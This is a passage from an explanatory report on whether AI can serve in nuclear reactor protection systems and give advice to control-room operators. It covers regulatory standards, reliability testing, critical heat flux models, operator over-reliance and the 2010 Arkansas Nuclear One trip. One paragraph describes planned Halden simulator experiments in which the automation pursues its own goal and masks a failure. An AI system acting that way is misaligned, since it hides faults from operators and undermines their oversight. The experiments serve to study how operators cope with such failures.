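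Neither the dial reader nor the fire detector would trip a reactor. The dial reader would monitor the gauges of an emergency protection system, which operators must check periodically to confirm that every channel's reading is acceptable. The fire detector would replace a person who inspects an area, in some cases every 15 minutes. The team assumed the worst case, in which both systems had to meet the rules for safety-related equipment. A plant that used the dial reader for its required checks would need a licence amendment, as Duke did.

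American regulations require protection systems to meet IEEE 603, an engineering standard from 1991. Reviewers look in particular for redundancy, independence, predictable behaviour, and diversity combined with defence in depth. They also examine how the developer checked the design and controlled changes to it. The table lists the main difficulties the team found.

| Requirement | Difficulty with image recognition | Suggested remedy |
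|---|---|---|
| Back-ups must not share the main system's faults | Developers often use the same public image collections and published models | Separate data and different types of model, or another sensor such as a thermal camera |
| The same inputs must give the same outputs within a known time | Retraining on the same images gives a different model, and small changes in an image can change the answer | Fixed test cases with acceptance limits, and comparisons between repeated trainings |
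| Independent reviewers must be able to check the design | Reviewers cannot follow the calculation inside the network | Methods that show which features of an image influenced the answer |
| Changes must pass the same checks as the original design | A model that keeps learning changes itself, and public data can change without notice | No learning in service, and a controlled copy of the data |

In the team's example of a hidden error, a model trained on pictures of fires that often include a firefighter may learn to report a firefighter as a fire. Testing the model on similar pictures would not reveal the error, because the firefighter and the fire would nearly always appear together.

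These models have two problems that freezing the network doesn't solve: two camera images of one dial are never exactly the same, and each round of training produces a different network. Al Rashdan and colleagues call the models inherently non-deterministic, which is too strong for a frozen network.

The team found "no accepted methods for quantifying software reliability", whether or not the software uses AI. Reviewers instead accept a combination of good development, testing and operating experience, but there is little operating experience with learned models. Testing also has practical limits. Technicians can test the dial reader by putting a specially made gauge in front of it, but they cannot repeatedly start fires in a nuclear plant to test fire detection. They could play videos of fires to the camera, though the screen's picture quality might affect the result.

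A network that tripped a reactor would probably read pressures and temperatures rather than pictures, so poor lighting and camera angles would not matter. More recent work on a quantity that underlies some trip limits shows that shared training data would still be a problem.

### Predicting critical heat flux

Water boiling on the surface of a fuel rod carries heat away very well, but only up to a point called the critical heat flux. Beyond it, heat transfer deteriorates sharply, and the metal cladding around the fuel can overheat and fail. OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* page describes it as an important design limit for the safe operation of reactors. Engineers express the margin as a ratio:

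margin = predicted critical heat flux ÷ actual heat flux

Engineers choose some trip limits so that the reactor shuts down before the ratio of critical heat flux to actual heat flux gets close to 1. Suppose a rod gives off 1.5 megawatts per square metre and a model predicts a critical heat flux of 2.25, for a ratio of 1.5. If the prediction is 25 per cent too high, the true critical heat flux is 1.8 and the true ratio is only 1.2. A prediction that is too low causes an early trip.

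Engineers predict critical heat flux with formulas and lookup tables fitted to experiments. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, ran an international comparison to see whether machine learning could do better. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions, including a neural network from the US regulator. The teams trained their models on 24,579 measurements from heated tubes, collected over 60 years. The organisers tested the models on 560 measurements that the teams had not seen.

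Within the range of the training data, the best models had one-third to one-half the error of the standard lookup table. The models were noticeably less accurate on tubes wider than any in the training data, although the best still had about half the table's error. Where measurements were missing, the models' predictions differed widely, sometimes even within the overall range of the data.

A reactor core consists of bundles of rods, and water can mix between the channels that separate them. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, therefore tested models trained only on tubes against 4,863 experiments with rod bundles. Some models predicted the critical heat flux directly. Others, known as hybrids, started from the lookup table and used a network to correct it. The results for the table and four of the six learned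 models were:

| Method | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle predictions off by more than 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 46% |
| Network | 7.6% | 20.2% | 39% |
| Table with network correction | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Network, also given the heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32% |
| Table with network correction, also given the heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43% |

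The most accurate model on tubes was the least accurate of these four on bundles, so a developer who chose by tube results would have picked the wrong one. All four still had a lower median error than the lookup table. This use of AI is more promising than replacing a simple comparison, because the existing method is far from perfect and the networks improved on the table. But fuel makers also fit formulas to tests of their own bundles, and the study did not compare the networks with those.

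Furlong and colleagues also measured how far the bundles differed from the training data. Only about 49 per cent of the bundle conditions lay inside the region that the tube data covered for models that did not use the heated length, and 36 per cent for models that did. The largest difference was in diameter, which for a tube is its width and for a bundle is a calculated value that describes the channel between the rods. A third of the bundle diameters were larger than any in the tube data.

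The lookup table, the benchmark models and the models in Furlong's study are all based on the same collection of tube measurements. Two protection channels could therefore use different kinds of network and both lack training data for wide flow channels. All the methods in Furlong's study also tended to err in the same direction, predicting too low a critical heat flux for bundles. That was the safe direction here, although individual predictions could still be too high. Some of the error may have come from the simulation that supplied the local conditions.

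Such a model would be safest to use at the design stage. Engineers could use its predictions to help choose a fixed trip limit, add a margin for its error, and have conventional equipment compare plant measurements with the limit. The trip would still rely partly on the model, but reviewers would have months to examine a fixed set of predictions. If the model ran inside a core protection calculator, its predictions would have to be correct for conditions that nobody had examined beforehand.

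### Approvals and standards

No regulator seems to have approved AI for a safety function in the highest class. In 2023, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* found that nuclear plants were using AI only for work unrelated to safety, and that American regulations did not explicitly address AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise on AI for real-time plant monitoring, but the participants worked on a mock safety case. In July 2026, Bye still considered the shutdown loop unready for AI.

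The general safety standards give little guidance on AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels (SILs), lists AI as a way of correcting software faults and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. It has no method for showing that a trained network meets a given SIL. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that developers build AI with very different techniques from those the safety standards recommend, so they need other arguments to show that it is safe. The IET knows of no generally agreed good practice for making those arguments.

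ISO/IEC TR 5469 extends IEC 61508 to AI. Hume (2024), an engineer at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, explains in the talk *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that it classifies each application by how well existing safety standards can handle the technology and by how the AI is used. The usage categories depend on whether the AI works during development or operation, and whether it performs the safety function, provides diagnostics or affects safety only indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant needs its shutdown system. TR 5469 defines terms and considerations but gives no rules for reaching a safety integrity level.

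Hume advises against combining an advanced technology with a demanding use. Using a large network to determine when to trip a reactor would do that. Using a critical heat flux model to help engineers choose a trip limit would count as a development use, though the model's errors could still affect the trip.

### How many tests a claim needs

Developers could try to test the network instead of looking inside it. To claim a failure probability of p per demand with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 3/p independent tests without a failure. This is the same rule applied to the Yokkaichi column's years of operation, with separate demands in place of years. The table assumes that each simulated demand takes ten minutes.

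| Claim | Testing needed without a failure | Time on one test rig |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 100 demands | 300 demands | 2 days |
| One in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 3 weeks |
| One in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 7 months |
| One in a million per hour | 3 million hours | 340 years |
| One in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

If the system fails once during the tests, the number of test demands needed to demonstrate a failure probability of one in 10,000 rises from about 30,000 to about 47,000, provided that the developers do not change the system. If they retrain the network to remove the fault, they have a new network and must restart the tests from zero.

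Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models, which predict future failures from past ones, still require excessive testing. Developers also can't write several versions of a program, test each one modestly and multiply the failure probabilities, because the versions may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the most demanding requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve and, more often, of what they can demonstrate.

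*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The class 1 target for the BWRX-300, one failure in 10,000 demands, is less extreme. Running thirty thousand simulated demands is feasible, especially on several rigs at once, so the number of tests required would not rule out a learned trip channel.

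### Tests that resemble real demands

The rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which the plant will need the trip. Suppose nine in ten real demands come from common events, such as a stopped pump, and the rest come from unusual ones, such as a slow leak combined with a faulty sensor. A network that handles every common event correctly but misses one in 50 of the unusual ones will fail once in 500 demands, 20 times the target rate. If the test set contains only common events, the network will still pass all 30,000 tests.

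The tests must also be independent. A developer could produce 30,000 runs by adding slightly different sensor noise to each of 30 simulated accidents a thousand times, but those runs may reveal little about how the network would handle a kind of accident not among the 30. A network that uses the recent history of its readings needs tests with realistic sequences, including slow drifts and sensors that fail partway through.

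Real events cannot supply enough tests. If 400 reactors each tripped once a year, it would take 75 years to collect 30,000 demands, and most would be mild. Developers must therefore rely on simulators, which are often weakest in extreme conditions. Furlong's team left out 72 cases in which the simulation failed to reach an acceptable solution. About 85 per cent of these involved low water flow. A reactor that has lost its pumps also has low flow, so leaving such cases out of a trip network's tests could remove some of the demands that matter most.

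The mix of demands can also change after the tests. New fuel, different equipment or a learned controller elsewhere in the plant could produce disturbances that were rare when the developers built the test set. The owner would then have to show that the old results still applied.

### A channel that may add trips

One option avoids most of this proof by letting the learned channel add a trip but never block one:

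trip if the conventional system calls for it OR the AI calls for it

Engineers can wire the shutdown circuit so that the AI can trigger a shutdown but can't block one. They put two switches in series in the circuit that holds up the control rods, one for the conventional system and one for the AI. Opening either switch cuts the current and drops the rods. If the AI's switch sticks closed, the conventional system can still open its own. The AI also must not share a processor with the conventional system or send it data, because either might disturb it.

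The safety case can then rely entirely on the conventional system and treat any extra trips by the AI as a bonus. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood study a related design for real-time systems in general, which pairs a highly reliable channel with a differently built one. Their argument does not require measuring how dependent the two channels' failures are. To claim credit for the AI's extra trips in the safety case, an owner would still need evidence of how often the AI caught what the conventional system missed.

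Letting an AI trip the reactor risks spurious trips, which are shutdowns of a healthy reactor. An AI channel that checks the plant once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, and the errors are unrelated, the AI will cause about 32 spurious trips a year. To limit them to one in ten years, it could give only one false alarm in 315 million checks. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out brief errors, but it would also delay necessary trips and would not help with persistent errors.

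A spurious trip that shuts down a 1,000-megawatt plant for a day costs $1.2 million in lost production if electricity sells for $50 a megawatt-hour. The trip also carries some risk, because the plant must remove the decay heat afterwards. Suppose the plant needs a trip once a year, the conventional system misses one in 10,000, and the AI would catch half of those. The AI would then prevent one missed trip every 20,000 years. But if the AI caused five spurious trips a year, and cooling failed after one trip in 100,000, those trips would cause one cooling failure every 20,000 years. If a missed trip and a cooling failure were equally bad, the AI would bring no net safety benefit.

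The owner therefore has to show that false alarms are rare, but normal operation provides plenty of data for this. The AI could run for years with its switch disconnected while engineers counted the trips it would have caused. Evidence that it detects real accidents would accumulate much more slowly.

### Holding back a trip

Plants also have a financial reason to want AI that can prevent spurious trips, for instance by recognising that a sensor has failed. Oconee's digital system already excludes failed sensors automatically, and engineers can check how it does so. A learned component with a veto would change the rule to:

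trip if the conventional system calls for it AND the AI agrees

If the conventional system and the AI must agree before the reactor trips, either can prevent a needed trip. Suppose the conventional system misses one demand in 10,000 and the AI wrongly disagrees once in 100. The combination misses about one in 99, so it would fail roughly a hundred times as often as the conventional system alone. The owner would have to show, with tests that covered the unusual accidents, that the AI almost never vetoed a real trip, however much money it saved by preventing spurious ones.

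### AI for diagnostics only

A more modest option is to keep AI out of the trip decision and use it to find faults in the protection system. The sensors would be a good place to start. Oconee's digital system still depends on the old sensors, and NEI Magazine describes blocked pressure lines and temperature sensors that fit badly in their housings, both of which slow the response. Software could find such problems before the next scheduled test by comparing the channels and analyzing small fluctuations in their signals. The data would leave the protection system through a one-way connection, and a technician would investigate any warning.

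False alarms cost working time, and a technician who takes a channel out of service to investigate leaves only three in operation. A missed fault does no harm as long as the plant keeps its normal tests. But the owner may want to save money by testing less often, and then the safety case starts to rely on the AI. For a fault that stays hidden until the next test,

average chance that the fault is present ≈ fault rate × time between tests ÷ 2

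If a channel develops such a fault once in 50 years, monthly tests leave it faulty about 0.08 per cent of the time. With yearly tests the figure is 1 per cent, twelve times as high. To justify the longer interval, the AI would have to detect at least eleven out of every twelve faults promptly. The owner would need evidence for that detection rate, including for faults that affect all the channels together.

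### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. Suppose one unit of a network calculates 3x − 2y and outputs zero if the result is negative. If x lies between 1 and 2, and y between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 1 and 6. This proves the bounds for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Verification software calculates such bounds for each layer in turn. If the final bounds are too wide to prove anything useful, the software divides the input range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation for each.

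The work needed for a proof can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Each unit of this kind is either active or zero, so 20 units have about a million possible combinations and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good software can eliminate many combinations at once, but the method is still most practical for small networks with few inputs. Keeping the network small may make it less accurate. The proof must also cover rounding errors on the computer that will run the network, and it must be repeated after any retraining.

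A proof also covers only the property that engineers have written down. They could prove that a network always calls for a trip above a certain pressure, but a simple comparison of the pressure with a fixed limit can already trigger that trip. If they want the network to recognise accidents that no simple rule describes, they may have no exact definition of the right answer to check it against. Proofs are more useful for partial guarantees, such as showing that a higher temperature never makes the network less likely to trip.

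Ordinary software can sometimes provide the guarantee more easily. In a critical heat flux calculator that starts from the lookup table, a few lines of code could prevent the network from raising the table's value by more than 5 per cent. Engineers would then only have to verify those lines and show that the trip limit had enough margin for a 5 per cent increase on top of the table's own error. However, the network could no longer fully correct the table where the table's value was much too low, so the reactor would sometimes trip earlier than necessary.

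## AI advice to operators in the control room

Developers have proposed AI tools that filter alarms, diagnose faults or suggest the next step in a procedure. Operators still control the plant, so the safety of these tools depends on how operators respond to their output, including when it is wrong.

When something abnormal happens, operators follow written procedures. Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle of reading the plant's state, comparing it with the procedure, deciding which branch applies, acting, and verifying the result. The crew repeats this many times under time pressure, and two operators can interpret the same procedure differently. An early mistake about which branch applies can lead them to correctly carry out a series of steps that don't suit the situation.

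### From sensor readings to a diagnosis

A single fault can set off a flood of alarms. If a pump stops, the flow falls and temperatures rise, and each change triggers its own alarms. A conventional filter uses fixed rules, such as hiding the low-flow alarm when the pump feeding that pipe has stopped. A learned filter could rank alarms by patterns in past or simulated events, including combinations that no rule covers. But Bye notes that operators often recognise a disturbance from the overall pattern of alarms, and a filter may remove part of that pattern. He suggests using such a system in addition to the operators' own analysis.

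Diagnosis tools try to identify the cause of a problem. Idaho National Laboratory has developed several versions of a computerised operator support system. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) explains that the system assesses the plant's condition and recommends actions but takes none itself. Argonne National Laboratory's tool, PRO-AID, compares live measurements with a digital twin. According to NEI Magazine, it uses physical principles as well as data and can detect faults such as biased sensors and cooling failures early.

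An invented example shows how physics can help identify a fault. A heater supplies 100 kilowatts to liquid sodium that flows round a loop at 2 kilograms a second, and a cooler removes the heat. The sodium should obey

heat gained = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Sodium's heat capacity is about 1.3 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so the sodium should warm by about 38°C in the heater. Suppose the sensor after the heater starts to read 10°C too high. The sodium would then appear to warm by 48°C, which would take about 125 kilowatts. That is more than the heater is supplying, so something must be wrong. A flow reading 25 per cent too high would give the same mismatch, so the software needs further checks to tell the two faults apart.

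| Check | Temperature sensor reads high | Flow sensor reads high | Cooler is partly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sodium gains as much heat as the heater supplies | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The flow matches the pump's speed | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The cooler removes as much heat as it should at these temperatures | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Each fault produces a different pattern of failed checks, so the screen can name the likely fault and show which checks failed. The operator can then look at a second thermometer before acting. Engineers can also review the checks in advance, which they cannot do with the inner workings of a large neural network. But a fault missing from the table may match no column or the wrong one.

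Argonne has tested PRO-AID at its Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, a facility for trying out equipment in liquid sodium. NEI Magazine calls the tests successful but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and mentions no trial with a control room crew. The tests are evidence that the method works on real equipment, but they don't show how much it would help operators.

### Information, advice and missing alarms

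NCC Group separates AI that provides information from AI that gives advice. An operator can check information, such as "the level in steam generator 2 is falling", on another display. Checking advice, such as "isolate steam generator 2", means working out why the AI recommends it and what else might explain the readings. NCC Group therefore considers it far more important for operators to give the right weight to advice than to information.

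The line between informing operators and advising them can be thin. An alarm filter only provides information, but by showing only ten of 200 alarms, it also implies that the other 190 can wait. NCC Group warns that omitted information can be much harder to notice than false information. A false reading may contradict another instrument, but if an alarm is missing, nothing on the screen looks wrong. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes two corresponding kinds of human error. An operator makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert, and an error of commission by following wrong guidance despite evidence against it.

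Wrong advice from an AI is more likely to matter when operators have little time to check it. Suppose a crew has ten minutes to restore cooling, and checking the AI's diagnosis takes eight. If the diagnosis proves wrong, they have two minutes left to find the real cause. If they skip the check, a wrong diagnosis has nearly the same effect as a wrong command to the equipment. Owners could make this worse by using AI to justify a smaller or less experienced crew. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a hypothetical nuclear control room with an AI alarm filter and sharply reduced staffing. Such a plant would have lost some of the people most likely to notice the filter's mistakes.

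Too many false alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose a diagnosis tool detects 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in only 1 per cent of checks on a healthy plant. If one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault, then

share of warnings that are real = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 9 per cent

Ten out of eleven warnings are false, even though the tool sounds accurate. Operators may learn to ignore its warnings, including the real one.

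### When people follow wrong advice

Engineers often say that people can trust a system when they mean that it performs well. Bye prefers to call this trustworthiness, a property of the system, whereas trust is the user's attitude. People may trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right.

AI advice affects the plant only through how operators act on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), appropriate reliance means the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists, as one possible sign of over-reliance, that people accept advice more often than the system is right. But an operator who accepts every answer isn't necessarily careless, because doing so gives the best average result when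 the AI is right more often than the operator and the operator cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. To rely on the AI appropriately, the operator needs some way to tell them apart.

A more detailed display does not necessarily help. In an experiment outside the nuclear industry, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single overall recommendation with a display that also gave and explained separate advice for each type of input data. The AI was right in 75 per cent of cases.

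| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode incorrect advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right response overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The richer display improved the overall result because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. They did not get better at telling when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way elsewhere, the display would help only if the AI were right in more than about 47 per cent of cases. A useful tool would be well above that figure in routine operation, but it might not be in a rare accident unlike its training data. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but following one wrong diagnosis in an accident could be far worse than rejecting several correct ones.

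Some evidence on how professionals respond to AI advice comes from medicine. Stein describes a study of clinicians in 13 US states in which an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the biased model alone. In several other medical studies, automated guidance led clinicians to change a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

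Pilots have made similar mistakes in cockpit simulators. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. Stein reports that expertise reduces this tendency but does not remove it, and that training with deliberate automation failures has the same limited effect. Unlike a single clinician, members of a nuclear crew can challenge one another and follow detailed procedures. But Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to irregularities that the automation had not flagged.

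### Licensed operators in a simulator

Evidence from nuclear crews comes mainly from research on ordinary automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The experiments tested whether crews perform better when displays show what the automation is doing, a design principle known as transparency.

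The first two experiments studied automated individual components, such as controllers and interlocks. In the third, an automatic system carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when needed. The table follows the account in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 studies.

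| Effect of the more transparent displays | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Automated procedures (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | No difference in the first; better in the second | No difference |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Reaching the goal of the task | Better | No difference |

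The first two experiments suggest that operators need to know why equipment failed, as well as which equipment failed. In the first, the system reported which equipment had failed but not why, and awareness did not improve. In the second, operators reported better awareness when spoken messages also gave the cause.

The third result is a warning for anyone designing an AI procedure assistant. In that experiment, the displays listed the current step, alerts, planned actions and past activity, yet the crews detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. One possible reason is that this information was on separate screens, so watching the automation may have taken attention away from the plant. In the component experiments, some of the information appeared beside the equipment on the normal displays. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the transparency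 principle to this kind of automation.

Laboratory studies are more favourable but show the same risk as the experiment on richer displays. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on the automation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, note that transparency usually improves people's use of advice but can bias them towards agreeing. Showing the automation's confidence doesn't seem to solve this, as *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that it didn't improve accuracy. The same paper points out that experts in realistic simulators often supervise automation that is already acting, whereas laboratory volunteers usually judge one proposal at a time. Good laboratory results may therefore not carry over to a crew managing a whole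 plant.

Designers also have to decide how much of the operators' work to automate. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a control room operator's decisions as a ladder, which they divide into levels of automation based on what information the operator processes and what they know at each stage. If an AI proposes steps for operators to approve, this approval protects the plant only if operators reject bad proposals.

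*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists misleading support to operators as one form of automation failure and describes a series of Halden project experiments planned to run until 2026. In these experiments, individual operators run a simulated small modular reactor while, for example, the automation pursues its own goal and masks a failure elsewhere in the process. The experiments are meant to show how such failures affect operators and what might help them cope.

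Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a recommendation to evaluate people and algorithms together when the technology performs well, when it is mediocre, and when it performs poorly. Nuclear researchers could copy the design of a medical experiment, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), in which each participant handled three emergencies without AI, three with AI information, and six with both information and recommendations. The researchers deliberately made some recommendations wrong, for an overall accuracy of 75 per cent, and did not tell participants how accurate the system was. With licensed crews, the same design could separately measure the benefit of information, the added benefit of recommendations, and the harm from wrong recommendations.

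### Explaining how and explaining why

Bye distinguishes two kinds of transparency. "Seeing-into" transparency explains how an algorithm works inside, which he does not expect from AI. "Seeing-through" transparency gives the reasons for the algorithm's conclusion, which he thinks is more useful to operators and may be achievable. Skraaning and colleagues use "seeing-through" differently, to mean technology so well designed that the user hardly notices it, as when someone operates a remote robot as if by hand. They discuss the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents as a case of automation deliberately designed to work unseen. Engineers who ask for "transparent" AI should therefore specify which meaning they intend.

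NCC Group is less hopeful than Bye that AI can explain its advice. It says current AI cannot give a meaningful reason for a particular output, and that an explanation helps only if it is correct and the operator can understand it. The problem is especially hard with large language models because they generate explanations the same way they generate answers. A model that wrongly diagnoses a leak can also produce a fluent, plausible argument for that diagnosis.

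The heat-balance example avoids this problem because its explanation is evidence the operator can check. If the screen attributes a fault to a temperature sensor and shows that the sodium seems to gain 25 kilowatts more than the heater supplies, the operator can verify both the heat gain and the heater power. A language model could help put such a result into words, as long as the failed checks came from the diagnostic software and stayed visible beside the text.

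### Estimating how often the crew will fail

A plant's risk analysis includes the chance that operators misread an event or take the wrong action. Engineers estimate this chance using human reliability analysis, in which they divide a job into tasks, estimate how often people fail at each, and adjust the figures for conditions such as stress, training and the time available.

Bye thinks existing methods may still work with AI. Most modern ones start from what the person has to do, and he believes the person's role matters more than the technology inside the tool. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), at the oil company Equinor, take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*. They would treat an AI that diagnoses a plant during an alarm flood as one more factor affecting how well operators perform a safety-critical task. But they criticise approaches to AI risk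 that rely too much on people as the last barrier.

NCC Group sees more of a break with the past, because human reliability analysis needs an accurate description of the system and clear criteria for success and failure, and AI often has neither. Operators may also have to recognise what NCC Group calls AI pathologies, such as hallucinations or a gradual loss of accuracy as the plant's data drift away from the training data. Some have no visible symptoms, because a plausible wrong answer looks like a right one. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing in *NuHF-Claw* that existing methods do not adequately cover even the new risks of digital control rooms.

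A simple calculation shows what an analyst would need to know:

chance of error = chance AI is right × chance of error with right advice + chance AI is wrong × chance of error with wrong advice

Suppose a crew misdiagnoses one event in 100 without AI and one in 500 with correct AI advice, and follows wrong advice 60 per cent of the time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar rate, 56 to 65 per cent, though its participants were not reactor operators.

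| AI diagnoses that are right | Crew's chance of error |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.8% |
| 94% | 3.8% |

An AI that is right 94 per cent of the time, a rate that Bye says satisfies some AI engineers, would make this crew almost four times as likely to misdiagnose an event. For the AI to do no harm, the crew would have to reject about 86 per cent of its wrong diagnoses. Even the tool that is right 99 per cent of the time helps only slightly. The real figures would also depend on the event, because unusual accidents are likely to confuse both the AI and the crew.

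The experiments support Bye's view of the form the analysis should take. Pilots followed wrong alerts from conventional automation, and the third Halden experiment found worse detection of deviations even though it involved no learned model. Both problems concern people's roles, and an analyst can include them in an ordinary human reliability model. But NCC Group is right that the numbers cannot come from old data. Operators have learned to recognise a broken gauge that sticks or reads zero, but a language model can be wrong in fluent, well-organised prose. The analyst needs simulator trials that include wrong advice to measure how often each version of the AI is wrong in each kind of event and how often trained crews notice.

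### Oversight without insight

Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. Operators can oversee a network without understanding how it calculates its answer. For example, they can reject a diagnosis because a second thermometer contradicts it. But they do need insight into the plant, an independent source of evidence and enough time to use it. Without these, the person approving the advice adds little protection. Stein calls this kind of oversight nominal and gives the example of Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, who accepted the system's classification of friendly aircraft as threats, and three people died. NCC Group warns that a person in such a position may serve mainly as someone to blame.

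Bye suggests mixing good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert, which he calls a wild idea. In a live emergency this would take time and might teach the crew to ignore good advice. It makes more sense in simulator training, where operators could practise finding the errors without putting the plant at risk.

The crew could also make their own diagnosis first, with the AI alerting them only if it disagrees. NCC Group describes such an independent check, which could reduce mistakes in complex or monotonous tasks. It keeps the AI from shaping the crew's first judgement, but it works only where there is time for two diagnoses. If the crew and the 94 per cent tool from the earlier example made unrelated mistakes, the AI would be wrong in about six of every seven disagreements and the crew in the other one, so the crew would have to take every disagreement seriously.

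## The 2010 Arkansas Nuclear One event and the handover between machine and operator

Operators who only receive advice from an AI already have control of the plant. When an automatic system is moving the equipment, they must first take control from it and know whether they have succeeded. In April 2010 an operator at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor power station, told a technician that a control system was in manual. The part that moved the control rods was still in automatic, and the reactor tripped. The system contained no AI, and engineers could write down exactly how it would respond to any reading.

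The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the event in Information Notice 2011-02, published on 31 January 2011 (NRC, *Information Notices*, 2011). The details come from the October 2010 draft of the notice, which Beaulieu sent to a colleague for comment (*IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*, 2010).

### Thirty-eight seconds

Unit 1 had just come back from refuelling and was running at about 20 per cent power, according to a heat balance, which calculates power from the heat the reactor gives to its water. The neutron detectors outside the core showed about 30 per cent. Technicians therefore planned to reduce the detectors' gain, the factor that turns their signal into a power reading, until the two figures agreed.

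The automatic control system used the same detectors to position the control rods. Bell (1997), in *Integrated Control System*, a training text for this type of reactor, explains that the rods move out when measured power is more than 1 percentage point below demand, and stop once the gap is under 0.25 points. If demand was 30 per cent, matching the uncorrected reading, and the technicians then brought the reading down to 20, the controller would calculate a shortfall of 10 points and pull the rods out, although nothing in the reactor had changed. To prevent this, the calibration procedure required a control room operator to switch the control rod station to manual first.

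The technician told the operator, "We are ready to place ICS to manual," referring to the integrated control system. The operator answered, "ICS is in manual." Nobody had switched the rod station to manual when the technicians began adjusting the gain.

The commission does not explain what the operator meant, but Bell's text suggests how the two could have misunderstood each other. The integrated control system (ICS) has separate manual and automatic stations for plant load, feedwater, reactor demand and the rods. The load station normally stays in manual even when engineers describe the whole system as fully automatic. "ICS is in manual" could therefore be true of one station but not of the relevant one. Switching the rods to manual lights an annunciator in the control room, but several other conditions light the same one.

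The rods withdrew for about 38 seconds. Indicated power rose from about 30 per cent to 49.55 per cent, or roughly half a percentage point a second. The commission does not give the true power at the end of the withdrawal. If the detector still had its old gain, it was reading 1.5 times the true power, which would have been about 33 per cent.

The protection system stopped the rise. According to the plant's account in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 27, 2010* (2010), one of the system's four channels tripped on high power, for which the limit was 50 per cent, and another on high reactor coolant pressure. Two tripped channels were enough to trigger a shutdown, and all the rods dropped into the core. The pressure reading helped because it did not depend on the detectors the technicians were adjusting. Seven safety valves on the steam side opened and closed again, and the plant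 needed no emergency cooling.

The commission concluded that the operators did not have time to finish diagnosing the withdrawal and stop it by hand. It blamed failure to follow the procedure, the miscommunication, the lack of a briefing before the job and poor supervision. NRC's *Human Factors Information System (HFIS)* (2014) lists what appears to be the same event and also faults the operators for failing to stop work. An information notice imposes no requirements, so the commission only asked other plants to consider whether something similar could happen there.

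Handovers continued to go wrong at other plants. The NRC's *Lapses in Operator Fundamentals*, a set of slides from about 2020, counts four trips in 18 months from lapses in basic operating practice. One lapse it describes occurred in March 2019, when operators mistakenly switched a generator's voltage regulator from automatic to manual.

### Five levels of automation

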